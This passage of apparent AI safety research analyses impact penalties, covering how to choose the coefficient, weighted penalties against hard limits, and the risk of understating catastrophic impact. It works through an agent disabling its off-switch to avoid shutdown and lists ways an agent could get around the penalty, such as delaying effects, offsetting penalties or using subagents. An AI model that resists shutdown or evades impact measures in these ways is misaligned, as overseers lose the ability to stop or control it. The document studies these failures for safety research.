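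The criterion fails in the three-plan example, where the catastrophe has only twice the impact of the useful plan. Multiplying that ratio by the utility difference of 0.4 between the useful plan and doing nothing gives 0.8, and a guarantee requires more than 1. A smaller utility difference requires a larger impact ratio. If reasonable plans differed by only 0.05 in utility, catastrophes would need more than 20 times the impact of those plans.

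### Why the first trial needs a unit of impact

The buffer is a ratio, so it does not determine the starting value of R. An operator might have a proof that catastrophes appear at three times the sufficient R, start at R = 1 because that seems small, and already be past the danger point on the first trial.

An earlier post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, suggests a physical unit. The designers build a device that makes one paperclip on request, and the impact the agent computes for using it becomes the unit for all other impacts. In case making a paperclip has an unusually large impact, the designers can instead use the smallest nonzero impact among 50 similar actions. TurnTrout recommends starting with R equal to the impact of one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time.

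Suppose reasonable plans have an impact of up to 1,000 paperclips and catastrophes at least 10,000, with a utility difference of 0.3 as before. A satisfactory plan is certain by R = 3,333, and a catastrophe is impossible below R = 10,000. Starting from R = 1, raising R by one paperclip at a time could take 3,333 trials, while doubling it reaches 4,096 on the thirteenth trial. Multiplying by ten goes from 1,000, which may be too little, to 10,000, where a catastrophe first becomes possible. Any factor below 3 is safe here because 10,000 is about three times 3,333, but someone who doesn't know that ratio can't use it to choose a safe factor.

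The stopping rule also has to hold when the people applying it are tempted to go further. *Towards a New Impact Measure* concedes Abram Demski's point that raising the budget gradually invites greedy reasoning. Once the agent is useful, one more small increase will always look tempting, and earlier increases that went well are no evidence about the next one. The post offers no automatic way to find the lowest workable level, but it argues that raising the budget slowly is still better than having no control over it.

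### Weighted penalties and hard limits

In a comment on TurnTrout's analysis, Donald Hobson argues for a hard limit on impact. His example is a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, which would probably involve taking over the universe. The plan would pass a weighted penalty at almost any coefficient, but a hard limit would exclude it regardless of its utility.

TurnTrout replies that utility has a maximum of 1, so no plan can offer a utility of 10^1000, and that a weighted penalty is fine if the buffer criterion holds. TurnTrout also mentions theoretical reasons against hard limits without giving them, but grants that the criterion is simpler for a hard limit, where it needs only the ratio of impacts, which is 10 in the worked example.

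The reply addresses Hobson's example but not the three-plan problem, in which utility is already bounded. A hard limit also has a weakness, which is that it does not penalize impact below the limit. At a limit of 9, an agent would prefer a plan with a utility of 0.71 and an impact of 8.9 to one with a utility of 0.70 and an impact of 1, and so come close to catastrophe for 0.01 more utility. At R = 4, a weighted penalty would give the first plan a net score of −1.5 and the second 0.45.

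A weighted penalty can also leave more room than the criterion guarantees. Suppose the only choices are doing nothing, a useful plan with a utility of 0.7 and an impact of 1, and a catastrophe with a utility of 1 and an impact of 10. The agent starts choosing the useful plan at R = 1.4 and the catastrophe at R = 30. These values differ by a factor of 21, compared with 10 for a hard limit, so neither form is always safer. When the utilities of the available plans are poorly known, the case for the hard limit is stronger, because its margin doesn't depend on them. A designer could also use both, with a weighted penalty to discourage waste and a hard limit that no utility can override.

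### Whether the measure puts catastrophes far away

Either form needs an impact measure that scores every catastrophe much higher than any reasonable plan. The trials cannot confirm this, because they show only the plans the agent chose. In the three-plan example, every trial down to λ = 0.13 looks the same, and these trials would be no different if the next plan were harmless.

A measure can badly understate an action's impact if it looks only one step ahead. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli consider an agent that will be shut down in two steps unless it disables its off-switch. Suppose a single auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The difference, before dividing by the scale,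 is 1. Comparing disabling the switch with actually being shut down would have given 250. A margin of ten would not cover a 250-fold error. The version of the method that looked several steps ahead avoided the error in this case and left the switch alone.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* lists other ways to get around the penalty, such as delaying an effect until the agent no longer counts it, or taking early steps that cancel a later penalty. *Impact Regularization* (Turner and Multicore) points to work on subagents, which are other agents that the first could use to escape current impact measures. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls a formal definition of low impact elusive.

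Armstrong and Levinstein think that changing the measure may not solve the problem. If people can tell that the AI did anything at all, the news might influence economic policy or the development of AI. Even useful plans would then have a large impact, and there might be no safe coefficient between those that make the AI do nothing and those that let it do far too much. They suggest exempting the AI's intended output, such as a message, from the penalty. This allows useful work, but the penalty no longer protects against a dangerous message.

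Some evidence supports attainable utility preservation. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate, and a single one often worked in SafeLife. This suggests that damage to one ability tends to damage many others, so the measure would be unlikely to miss large harms. But these are small artificial worlds whose designers knew which side effects to look for. The buffer criterion also assumes that the agent finds exactly the best plan, and an agent that is still learning may follow a plan that isn't optimal for any value of λ.

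TurnTrout accepts that any estimate of the ratio between catastrophic and reasonable impacts will be informal. A designer can list catastrophes and compute the measure for each in simulation. This may expose a bad measure, as the off-switch did, but the bound also has to hold for catastrophes nobody thought to list.
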